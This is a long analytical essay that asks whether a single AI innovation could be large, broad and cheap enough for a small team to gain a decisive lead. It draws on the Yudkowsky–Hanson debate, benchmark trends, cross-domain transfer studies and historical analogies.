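According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that scores the two men's predictions, the computing power for large training runs doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020. At that pace it grows tenfold in about 20 months. The benefit of one idea from 2017, which doubled with each tenfold increase in computing power, would therefore have kept doubling every 20 months for years. A chart of yearly progress would show a steady climb, even though a single idea caused much of it. A team that found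 such an idea but could only afford a small computer would see little of the gain at first.

The evidence for this is still thin. Several earlier studies found that changing a model's architecture hardly alters how fast its performance improves with computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from the scores of existing models, included too few starting models of different sizes to test the question. The answer also depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison, because the same new method can look like a large advance over an LSTM but a small one over an early transformer.

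### Step sizes on a broad index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into a Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, but Epoch AI intends a gain of ten points to be equally impressive anywhere on it. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

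Between March 2023 and June 2026, the best score rose from 126.2 to 162.5. The largest steps from one record holder to the next were these:

| New record holder | Release | Step in points | Equivalent at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 6.6 | 5.7 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 6.0 | 5.2 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 3.2 | 2.7 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2.8 | 2.4 months |
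| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.5 | 2.1 months |

OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Together they added 12.7 points, over a third of the rise in those three years. Later steps averaged less than two points.

The trend of 14 points a year begins with o1-mini, so it already includes the gain from o1. A fairer baseline is the progress of the best models without this kind of reasoning, which Epoch AI puts at 6 points a year. At that rate, the 12.7-point gain equals 2.1 years of progress. The records from March 2023 to June 2024 alone give a rate of about 3 points a year, at which the same gain equals 4.2 years.

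The lower rate would put o1 over the first condition's threshold, since both models came from one company within a year. But that rate is estimated from five models over fifteen months, and the 90% range for GPT-4, the first of them, is more than nine points wide. Two years is a better estimate, though it may be somewhat low because developers could also use reasoning models to improve non-reasoning ones.

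That makes o1 the closest thing in the recent record to a very large and broad advance, although rivals matched it within months. The release also fits Grace's observation that jumps in a technology often come with a lasting change of pace. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on several measures at about the time the first reasoning models appeared. It warns that the speed-up may be less general than it appears from the headline numbers, because most suitable tests cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

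Any index of released models can also misrepresent how large the ideas behind them were. A company that releases a model every month will show smaller steps than one that releases a model every year, even if their researchers make the same discoveries. Companies may also train their models to do well on the tests in the index.

More recent releases have brought much smaller gains than the two o1 steps. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GPT-6 Astra at 166, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It was four points above OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain equal to about three and a half months of progress. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

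Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, lists striking achievements, including a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, gives Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its own broad index. On the same index, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60 and the September version of Astra about 57, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). A gain of about eight points over the September Astra in ten weeks is fast, but this version of the index doesn't go back far enough to show how many months of typical progress that represents.

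Scores like these can also leave out large drops in cost. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on a test of professional work while costing less than a third as much per task.

### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on a single test can rise in large jumps. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the best model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

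ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In a statement that OpenAI published, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called it a "meaningful step change" in performance.

A leap in a test score from 30% to 63% in six weeks may reflect the same improvement as a rise of a few points on Epoch AI's index, though it looks far more dramatic. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve as its general ability rises, steep in the middle and flat near 0% and 100%. If *p* is the score, the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), then rises in a straight line with ability.

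Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%, has log-odds of −5.29 and an index value of 155.0. Opus 5, which scored 30.16%, has log-odds of −0.84 and an index value of 161.6. The log-odds therefore rose by about 0.67 per index point. Going from 30.16% to Astra's 62.7% adds another 1.36, which corresponds to about two index points, or less than two months of ordinary progress. Astra was about 3.5 points above Opus 5. This estimate is based on only two models, and developers may have prepared their models for games of this kind once the test was public. Still, the leap can be explained without a sudden advance in general ability.

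The result also depends on the software around the model. ARC Prize measured 99.9% for Astra, 37 points higher, with a setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and condenses long conversations. A business that needs exactly this skill benefits however the gain came about, but a gain from better use of the same model is not much evidence of a jump across half of all mental work.

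### How the two debaters' predictions have held up

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written when GPT-4 was among the newest models, reviews the original debate's posts and talks and puts Hanson slightly ahead. It credits Yudkowsky with dismissing Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that Hanson had thought promising. Yudkowsky was also right to expect AI before brain emulations, though both men were very unsure about the timing.

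Hanson predicted more accurately how much AI projects would have in common. Yudkowsky expected their designs to differ so much that an improvement to one would rarely help another, but most developers adopted the transformer and built on each other's work. According to the essay, Hanson was also closer on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even a 1996 one, but almost all the success in AI since 2012 has needed far larger machines.

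Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two, separated the AI of the time from human level, while Hanson expected thousands of small ones. The essay favours Hanson, partly because OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman described GPT-4 as the result of a hundred little improvements. The later finding that two changes may explain most of six years of algorithmic progress makes this conclusion less certain. Both accounts could be true if a few ideas account for most of the efficiency gains but a product needs hundreds of others before it works well.

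According to the essay, it is hard to say who was right about human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero learned without it, but DeepMind's program for the more complicated game StarCraft II was first trained on human games, and language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

Some readers disagreed with parts of the essay's scoring. One pointed out that developers mostly train new systems from scratch and discard the old ones, which he thought would have surprised Hanson more than Yudkowsky. Another said Yudkowsky had clearly done better on general architectures and on how soon powerful AI might arrive, while Hanson had clearly done better on computing power, huge investments and large projects that sell to the world.

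The debaters have not moved closer to agreement. In 2022, Hanson wrote in *Foom Update* that architecture did substantially influence the new AI systems, though perhaps no more than it had influenced earlier AI. He also noted that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, and concluded that foom looked no more likely than before. Yudkowsky has said of both AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 that reality went further in his direction than he had argued in the debate. Christiano has complained that Yudkowsky treats such cases as a track record without naming similar events in advance that the two could bet on.

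### What would change the estimate

At 14 points a year, an advance worth three years of progress would be a step of 42 points on Epoch AI's index, more than six times the largest so far. At the slower rate of 6 points a year, it would be a step of 18 points. An advance that large would be strong evidence for local foom, especially if it also appeared in work where answers are hard to check. A second jump as large as AlphaGo Zero's would also be strong evidence if it happened in a field with heavy investment, where Christiano's explanation would not apply.

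Another reader of Hanson's reply on AlphaGo Zero suggested watching whether AI systems keep gaining abilities without becoming more complicated, and Hanson agreed that this was the relevant kind of evidence. His own view would gain support if the steps kept getting smaller as budgets grew, and if further ablations showed that most progress came from many minor changes.

Christiano has proposed an economic test. He expects world output to double within four years at some point before it first doubles within one year. Yudkowsky does not think this test would settle much, because regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy until a far more powerful system appeared.

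The record of AI so far gives no reason to lower the range of 0.1% to 1% a year, because an index that covers three years would usually miss an event that happens once a century. Three near misses in under ten years give some reason to raise it, since that is more than the citation data would suggest. AlphaGo Zero was large enough but narrow, the o1 models were broad but probably two thirds of the required size, and the transformer may have been large enough but took years to deliver its gains. A range of 0.5% to 2% a year seems reasonable, or 10% to 33% over twenty years. Figures near the bottom of that range fit the expectation that AGI will come from today's crowded field of language models, while figures near the top fit the expectation that it will come from a neglected idea.

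## Whether one improvement could raise performance on almost every mental task

AlphaGo Zero's jump in performance was limited to Go, but the second condition requires an advance that helps greatly with at least half of all mental work, measured by value. Whether one innovation could do that depends on how much the abilities behind that work have in common.

### Hanson's thousands of modules

Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them. He doesn't think any single thing in a mind produces that average. A brain or a large software system contains thousands of modules, parts that each do a fairly narrow job, and most tasks need many modules at once. To become much better than everyone else at mental tasks in general, a project would have to improve most of its modules, which he considers far too much innovation for one small team.

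Suppose a task passes through ten modules in turn and spends a minute in each. If a team makes one module ten times faster, the task takes 9.1 minutes instead of 10, which makes it about 10% faster. Even if that module took no time at all, the task would be only 11% faster. Speeding up five modules tenfold makes the whole task 1.8 times as fast, and speeding up nine makes it 5.3 times as fast. With a thousand equal modules, a tenfold improvement to one saves less than 0.1% of the time. Reliability works in a similar way. If each of ten modules works correctly 90% of the time, and one error ruins the result, the task succeeds 35% of the time. Perfecting one module raises that to 39%.

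The example assumes that the modules take equal time. If one of them took nine of the ten minutes, making it ten times as fast would make the whole task 5.3 times as fast. The example also assumes that an improvement affects only one module. If the same learning process produced all ten, and a better process made each of them ten times as fast, the whole task would be ten times as fast. Most of the dispute is about whether such a process exists.

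In *Irreducible Detail*, Hanson compares intelligence to subjects whose general theories leave out a great deal that takes a lot of work to learn. For example, there is no general way to break all codes, so code breakers need to know many things about particular codes. He thinks being smart likewise depends on having many tools, each only partly general. If so, there may be no powerful theory of intelligence for a team to discover.

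A reader replied that thermodynamics sets a fixed limit on prediction, whereas financial markets are hard to predict because traders adapt to any theory that works. It isn't clear that intelligence is like either. A better way to recognise images doesn't stop working when rivals adopt it, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, or the general factor. Hanson points out that overlapping modules would produce this pattern without any single shared source of ability. Suppose there were 1,000 modules whose quality varied independently from person to person, and each test drew equally on 300 of them chosen at random. Any two tests would then share about 90 modules, and their scores would correlate at about 0.3, although no module would affect every test. Improving one module would help with 30%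 of the tests, but that module would contribute only 1/300 of the score on each of them. *g* is therefore weak evidence for either side.

Hanson also compares AI to industry. Someone in the year 1000, told that "industry" was coming and involved iron and coal, might have imagined a blacksmith creating it in his workshop and using it to make the whole town obey him. Industry actually took thousands of inventions and exists in thousands of places. Hanson thinks people make the same mistake when they imagine one project inventing superintelligence.

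His own account of the Industrial Revolution complicates this comparison. He told Open Philanthropy that its main cause was new ways for experts to communicate, such as scientific societies, rather than inventions like the steam engine. A better way to share ideas can improve almost every trade, so it resembles a better learning method more than a better module. But it works only when many people use it, so a single blacksmith could not have kept it to himself.

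### What human and chimpanzee brains suggest

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a common source of ability is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are about four times as large, but Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that size can't be the main explanation, because evolution can change the size of an organ quickly. If a larger brain had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, into a modern person, the change would probably have taken much less time. He concludes that most of the difference lies in better algorithms, which are also useful for tasks that didn't shape their evolution, such as programming computers. He calls human intelligence "significantly more generally applicable" than that of chimpanzees, but doesn't call it fully general.

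Yudkowsky also considers bottlenecks. Suppose every meal needs a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of effort, but the first hot dog takes one, the second two, and so on. Nine meals then take 54 units. If buns took no effort, that would save nine units, but a tenth hot dog takes ten, so 54 units would still produce only nine meals. A brain with a bottleneck like this would gain little from a more efficient part. Evolution could instead shrink the brain and save energy.

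The brains of human ancestors grew, and the human brain now uses about 20% of the body's energy. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. This is decent evidence against severe bottlenecks, but it doesn't show that the gains came from one change. Many small improvements could have accumulated over several million years. *A natural history of the human mind* (Sherwood, Subiaul and Zawidzki, 2008) describes substantial changes in both the size and the organisation of the brain since humans and chimpanzees last had a common ancestor.

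Hanson attributes most of human success to culture. He cites *The Secret of Our Success*, in which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans pulled ahead once they could pass enough knowledge and behaviour from one generation to the next. A small change in the brain could then have had enormous effects, because it let humans accumulate more knowledge and skill than any individual brain could match. Yudkowsky recalls Hanson calling this a one-time gain. Hanson told Open Philanthropy that a large enough community of varied AIs might also advance faster through something like cultural evolution, though he noted that computers have long been able to share knowledge easily.

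Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly between their brains for a million years. He also doubts that humans have already gained most of the benefit of sharing knowledge, because people pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, whereas AIs might copy them whole. He grants that the first step, from accumulating no knowledge to accumulating a little, may be worth more than all the later ones. But the printing press came long after speech and writing, and the gains that followed it seem larger than they would be if nearly all the benefit had come from that first step.

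Hanson's explanation fits the timing better, because people with roughly modern brains lived for more than a hundred thousand years before farming began. But it still requires a general ability. Children can learn whatever their culture contains, including chemistry and accounting, which did not exist when human brains evolved. This suggests that one ability, learning from others, supports a very wide range of tasks, although individual brains deserve less credit once culture is taken into account.

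### Is the cortex one algorithm?

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, handles much of perception, language and planning. In *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, Dean, Corrado and Shlens (2012) ask whether the mind consists of fairly independent units, whether the cortex runs a single algorithm on many kinds of input, and whether a cortex that scales well can explain the gap between humans and other primates. A brain could use one algorithm everywhere and still end up with many specialised parts.

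The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that every region of the cortex performs the same basic operation. The regions look alike under a microscope, and he thought they did different jobs because they had different connections. *How uniform is the neocortex?*, an essay on LessWrong, reviews evidence for this idea:

- When researchers routed visual signals to the hearing region of infant ferrets, the region developed into a working visual system.
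- Blind people use their visual cortex to read Braille and to find objects by echo.
- A man who lost the left half of his brain at the age of five grew up with above-average intelligence, finished college and held a steady job.

The essay also offers an alternative explanation, that each brain region could carry several inherited programs and switch one on depending on the signals it receives, much as a stem cell can become skin or muscle. The author once thought this was the most likely explanation, but changed their mind when similar neural networks learned to recognise images, produce speech and play Go. Those successes show that general learning methods exist, but not that the brain uses one.

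Other evidence points towards specialisation. *structuring intelligence* stresses that brain regions differ consistently in their types of nerve cell and how those cells connect. A discussion on LessWrong, *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, mentions the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that people often fail in abstract form but solve easily when it is about a familiar situation. A single general reasoning ability should handle both versions. There is no good measure of expert opinion. *Survey on cortical uniformity* received replies from six of the 135 neuroscientists contacted.

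One participant in the LessWrong discussion accepts that adult brains contain many specialised modules but thinks a general learning system builds them. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* frames the question as whether the modules are evolved or learned. If they are learned, Hanson could be right that the adult brain has many modules but wrong about where a single improvement could matter. A better learning system would build better modules, but it would need time and suitable experience to do so.

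### Many services or one system

Some tasks that seem to need general intelligence turn out not to. Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* that people once expected a great chess player to need abstract concepts and flexible plans, but a special-purpose program was enough. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* quotes his speculation that general reasoning might also come from "some surprisingly simple algorithm". But chess is at least as good evidence that a single improvement would not help with most mental tasks, because a chess program can't do anything else.

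The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler argues in his report *Reframing Superintelligence* that many AI services could together provide general ability. One service might interpret a request, another suggest ways to carry it out, and others develop, test and monitor the resulting system. Performing a task and learning to perform it well would be separate services. Customers could get almost any mental work done without anyone building a single agent that does everything.

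*How Lumpy AI Services?* by Hanson quotes several critics of the report. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expects separate services to come first, because structured systems tend to be ready sooner and need less computing power. But he thinks a unified agent would do better at most tasks once somebody could build it. In computer vision and language, systems that learned a whole task had already beaten systems that people had divided into parts. Peter McCluskey, who was mildly persuaded by Drexler, suspects that modularity matters less in machine learning than in ordinary software. He also worries that if people had to divide the search for a cancer cure into narrow goals and check each one, the cure might arrive hours or even months later than a unified agent could deliver it.

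Another critic argues that many complex tasks don't divide cleanly, and that services needing similar abilities might as well merge. Hanson replies with an analogy to firms, which usually grow only where activities need close coordination or are hard to buy under contract. Marx expected capitalism to produce a few giant companies instead, and Hanson thinks people new to software make a similar mistake when they underestimate how much internal structure large systems need. He thinks even the best machine-learning systems have a lot of structure, and that broader ones will need more.

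This argument is mainly about how many products there will be, not how widely one innovation applies. A thousand separate services could all come from the same training method, so a better method could improve them all. A single unified agent might instead get its abilities from thousands of small improvements. Drexler's model makes local foom less likely mostly because anyone could buy the service that develops other services.

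### What language models show

Language models partly support Shah's view. Developers first train one network to predict text, then adjust it to be useful. The same model can then translate, write software and answer medical questions, which used to require separate programs. But its abilities depend on a vast amount of human writing, and companies then add much more specialised training. Progress is also uneven, as shown by the newest models' mixed results in mathematics and software engineering.

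Researchers can test whether an improvement is general by training a model on one subject and measuring its performance in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models that were strong at mathematics and found that most had not carried their gains over to other fields. In a controlled experiment, they then trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a mid-sized open-weight model, only on mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to correct answers.

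| Test | Before (%) | After mathematics training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 |

The gains in science and programming are substantial for a model that practised neither. The largest gain was in planning, but the model's initial score there was so low that part of the gain may come from learning how to answer that kind of question at all. Its scores on medical questions and following instructions barely improved. When Huan and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, its average score on four tests that need little reasoning fell from 46% to between 21% and 29%.

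Later work makes the transfer from mathematics to other tasks look less dependable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and a second model, Google's Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help on every other task.

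Cheng and colleagues think reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. They compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the original model's attempts at the same question. But a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts, so these strategies need not be new. If Cheng and colleagues are right, mathematics training would help with tasks that need the strategies it rewards and hurt performance on tasks that need the ones it suppresses.

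Transfer also works better in some directions than in others. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), practice in any of four domains improved a small model's mathematics, but its logic and puzzle scores hardly rose without practice on logic and puzzles. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, programming and science gained from training in other fields, while logic, simulation and questions about tables gained little. It notes that the original training data contained less material on the latter group. Even within mathematics and programming, easier tests improved more than hard ones.

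Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, report a more impressive case. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model further on puzzles alone, and the ceiling of its performance on very hard mathematics rose from 16% to 36%. Worked examples of puzzles contributed 7 points, standard reinforcement learning added another 6, and the rest of the gain came from other parts of their method. The model had presumably already seen plenty of mathematics, so the puzzles may have taught it to use knowledge it already had.

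Hanson's view can explain most of these results. The models learned from a vast amount of human culture, which contains the detail he considers essential, and practice in one field improves only those fields that share parts with it. If ability came mostly from a common source, mathematics practice should not help one model and harm another on the same test.

A defender of the common-algorithm view can reply that these experiments test whether a learned skill is general, when the relevant question is whether the learning method is. The results look much better for Yudkowsky on that question. The same kind of reinforcement learning improved performance in mathematics, programming, science, logic and puzzles when researchers supplied problems from each field. A method that learned twice as much from every example could help in all of them, even if no skill transferred between them. Yudkowsky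 has been cautious about language models. In a written exchange with Ngo, he called GPT-3 some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, which he thought was close to Christiano's. He did not think it showed that a much larger version of the same design would reach human level.

A general method still needs problems to practise on and a way to score the answers. Mathematics and programming have plenty of problems with answers that are easy to check, but much paid mental work, such as management or negotiation, has no quick test of success. Better reinforcement learning could therefore be a huge advance and still miss the threshold of half of all mental work by value. An advance that let AI learn a job from a few examples and ordinary feedback, as a new employee does, would be much more likely to reach it.

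An advance large enough to meet the first condition seems to have a 25% to 50% chance of also being wide enough. Two of the three near misses, the transformer and the o1 models, applied widely, although the best-measured gains from o1 are in fields where a computer can check the answers. Someone who accepts Hanson's account of modules might put the chance below 10%, while someone who expects the next great advance to be a better way of learning might put it above 80%.

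## Whether a small team could find it, by theory or with limited computing power

The third condition requires that fewer than 1,000 people produce the advance, spending at most somewhat over $10 billion a year. The companies that build the largest AI systems exceed at least one of these limits. When Hanson restated the local foom claim, he suggested that a small team might stay below both with an innovation based more on mathematics and basic theory than most software is, since theory needs little equipment.

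### How theory can replace machines and trials

A good idea can substitute for a great deal of hardware. Sorting a list of a million items by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts short pieces of the list and then combines them, needs about 20 million. This idea, which fits on a page, therefore speeds up sorting about as much as a computer 25,000 times as fast would, and the advantage grows with the length of the list.

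Theory can also replace trial and error. Suppose a learning system involves ten design choices with two options each, and only a full test shows whether a combination works. At $1 million per test, trying all 1,024 combinations costs about $1 billion. If theory settles eight of the choices, four combinations remain, and testing them costs $4 million.

Machine learning usually makes up for a lack of theory with more computation. In its work on the brain's computing power, Open Philanthropy describes training as a way to turn computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. For example, a company with no theory of translation can still train a network to translate. This is expensive, partly because it takes so many experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, and that more of that computing went to experiments than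 to the final training of the models it released.

Yudkowsky thought AI might need insight more than scale. In his 2011 debate with Hanson, which *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* quotes, he compared building a mind with building a star. He said a star is hard to build because it takes an enormous amount of hydrogen, while a mind may only seem hard to build because we are confused about how to do it. He expected progress from very bright researchers with the freedom to explore, and little from governments that add staff and computers.

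He also argued that science gains little from extra scientists. Their number grew greatly after 1970, yet he thought science made no more real progress from 1970 to 2010 than in the previous forty years. One explanation he considered is that discoveries have to come in sequence, so extra researchers mostly wait for the next step. If a field's output rises with the square root of its headcount, 10,000 researchers achieve only ten times as much as 100. A small team with a better approach could then catch up much more easily, because it would have to overcome a tenfold disadvantage rather than a hundredfold one.

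### The case against lone geniuses

*Lone Genius Bias*, a 2013 LessWrong essay, accepts that doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the speed of progress, but suggests a simpler reason: the remaining problems keep getting harder. If so, a field needs more and more people just to maintain its pace, and a small team falls further behind.

The essay also argues that people give individuals too much credit for collective work. Some believe, for example, that Einstein invented the atomic bomb. Nobel Prizes increasingly go to several people at once, and single-author papers have almost disappeared from many sciences. The essay attributes this mistake to humans having evolved in small bands, where one person could be responsible for a major achievement.

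This is a good reason to distrust stories about geniuses, but it is weaker evidence about where the decisive idea comes from. Thousands of people helped detect the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 2012, and the Nobel Prize went to two of the theorists who had predicted it decades earlier. Whether this counts as the work of a small team depends on whether the prediction was useful on its own.

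Hanson expects most innovation to come from detailed practice and only a small fraction from abstract theory. On his view, a correct theory of learning would leave most of the work of building AGI undone.

A small team can also succeed without a theory, by accumulating many improvements. In 2015 a program by one developer, David Wu, beat leading human players of Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The program had gained roughly 400 Elo points in the year before. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few more added 25 to 35 each, and many added less. One person could find enough improvements because the program only had to play Arimaa.

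Some of the early interest in theory came from a concern for safety and had little to do with speed. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, from around the start of 2014, Yudkowsky described a plan to gather people who could map out the theoretical problems and to raise money for them. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), guessed that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs. He and Yudkowsky preferred theory because they wanted an AI that was safe by design, so their choice is only weak evidence that theory would reach AGI first. Large language models also look much more like the kluge Muehlhauser described than like a design derived from theory.

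### Three inventions that started small

Public-key cryptography is probably the best example of the kind of breakthrough the hypothesis requires. Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to agree on a secret key over a public channel.

Here is their method with very small numbers. Both people know the numbers 5 and 23. One secretly picks 6, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and announces the remainder, which is 8. The other secretly picks 15 and announces 19 in the same way. The first person then raises 19 to the power of 6, and the second raises 8 to the power of 15. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper hears 5, 23, 8 and 19. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary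 computer to work out the key from them.

A few people discovered public-key cryptography with almost no equipment, and three employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had secretly found equivalent methods by 1974. It now protects much of the world's electronic commerce. But it does one job, and mathematicians could check on paper that it worked. A learning algorithm is harder to judge because its inventors usually have to run it to find out what it can learn.

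The atomic bomb also began with theory. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, argued in a memorandum of a few pages that a few kilograms of one form of uranium might be enough for a bomb. The Manhattan Project needed over 100,000 people to act on this idea. More than 80% of its budget went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and about 4% to the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the weapons. The project cost roughly 0.3% of American output a year, which is far above 0.01% of world output. If AGI is like the bomb, the people with the idea will need an industry before they can use it.

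The transformer falls between these two cases. Eight researchers at Google published it in 2017. They trained the larger of their two main models in three and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. Even with many failed experiments, the discovery was very cheap by industry standards. ChatGPT, the first great commercial success to use the design, came out five years later, and Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that companies needed most of that time to scale up.

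A small team could probably have recognised at least part of the transformer's advantage. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared transformers with older LSTM networks in models of at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is tiny by current standards. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better level. The study estimates that the advantage was about 77-fold at the computing budgets typical of 2017. A few people with a few chips could therefore have seen the gap widen, but they would have had to know which of many promising designs to test.

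Small teams sometimes produce hit video games. Markus Persson began *Minecraft* by himself in 2009, and Microsoft bought his company for $2.5 billion in 2014. A few people can succeed in that market because one new idea can make a cheap game more fun than an expensive one. Companies that develop self-driving cars, by contrast, mostly have to raise billions before they have anything to sell. AGI could be more like *Minecraft* if a small prototype is already useful enough to fund or carry out the next step in its development.

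### Byrnes's case for a simple algorithm

Steven Byrnes's 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1* gives the most detailed recent argument that a small team could find the breakthrough. He doubts that large language models will ever reach AGI. He expects someone to discover a different learning algorithm, similar to the brain's, with a fairly simple core.

His main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit into the human genome, which contains about 750 megabytes and also has to describe the rest of the body. Like Yudkowsky, he points out that people use this brain for work that didn't exist when it evolved. He concludes that an AI with a comparable algorithm wouldn't need a separate research project for each new job, because it could work out how to do industrial design or control a robot, as a person does.

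If Christiano is right about crowded fields, someone should have found such a valuable algorithm already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential, but he notes that some simple ideas took a long time to appear, such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, has been unsolved since 1859 despite a $1 million prize. Its proof might be long and intricate, or short but hard to find.

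Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the work that remains once the new kind of AI is clearly relevant to AGI. He thinks getting to that point is most of the job, and he notes that people have already spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex without success. So the team that finishes might be tiny, but it would build on the work of a very large field.

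Byrnes thinks the rest would go fast, as it did with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. It was hard to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but it took little extra work to go far beyond that. Once a brain-like AI could do serious intellectual work, he sees no obstacle that would take hundreds of person-years to overcome. If researchers got stuck on a detail, they could look for the answer in about 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

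The history of language models gives him some support. In February 2026, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argued that the core learning algorithm has become at most ten times as efficient since 2018, apart from the transformer itself. His check was nanochat, a small open project that matches the performance of OpenAI's GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this might break down as follows:

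- cheaper hardware, 6-fold
- better training data, 8-fold
- a better learning algorithm, 5-fold
- tuning to the particular hardware, 2.5-fold

Only the last two require ingenuity about the algorithm and how to run it, and together they account for a 12.5-fold gain in seven years. If this is typical, a small team's first working version of a new algorithm wouldn't be hopelessly inefficient compared with a version that thousands of researchers could develop later.

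The breakdown is a guess that happens to fit the total, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. Beren Millidge also gives data a large role, arguing in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data, although he admits he has no detailed evidence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also counts better data as part of software progress and calls the usual name, "algorithmic progress", a misnomer. Good data can take a lot of people and money to produce, which is bad for a small team unless its algorithm can learn without such data, as Byrnes expects.

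A larger problem is that nanochat only reproduces an old result, so it doesn't show how much work it took to get from GPT-2 to models that follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. Byrnes leaves these changes out of his efficiency figure because they are hard to measure, though he calls them important. A basic transformer fits into a few hundred lines of code, yet thousands of people have spent years making transformers as capable as they are now. His argument holds only if the next algorithm doesn't need that much work. The huge investments in AI so far are also mild evidence against him, since people who thought AGI would need a lot of capital had more reason to expect such investments.

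### What the brain implies about computing power

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so over its first eighteen years it uses around 3,200 kilowatt-hours, or about $500 worth of electricity. A 100-megawatt data centre uses that much in two minutes. So a system can learn to do human work with very little energy. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find the brain's design, and computer chips work differently from nerve cells.

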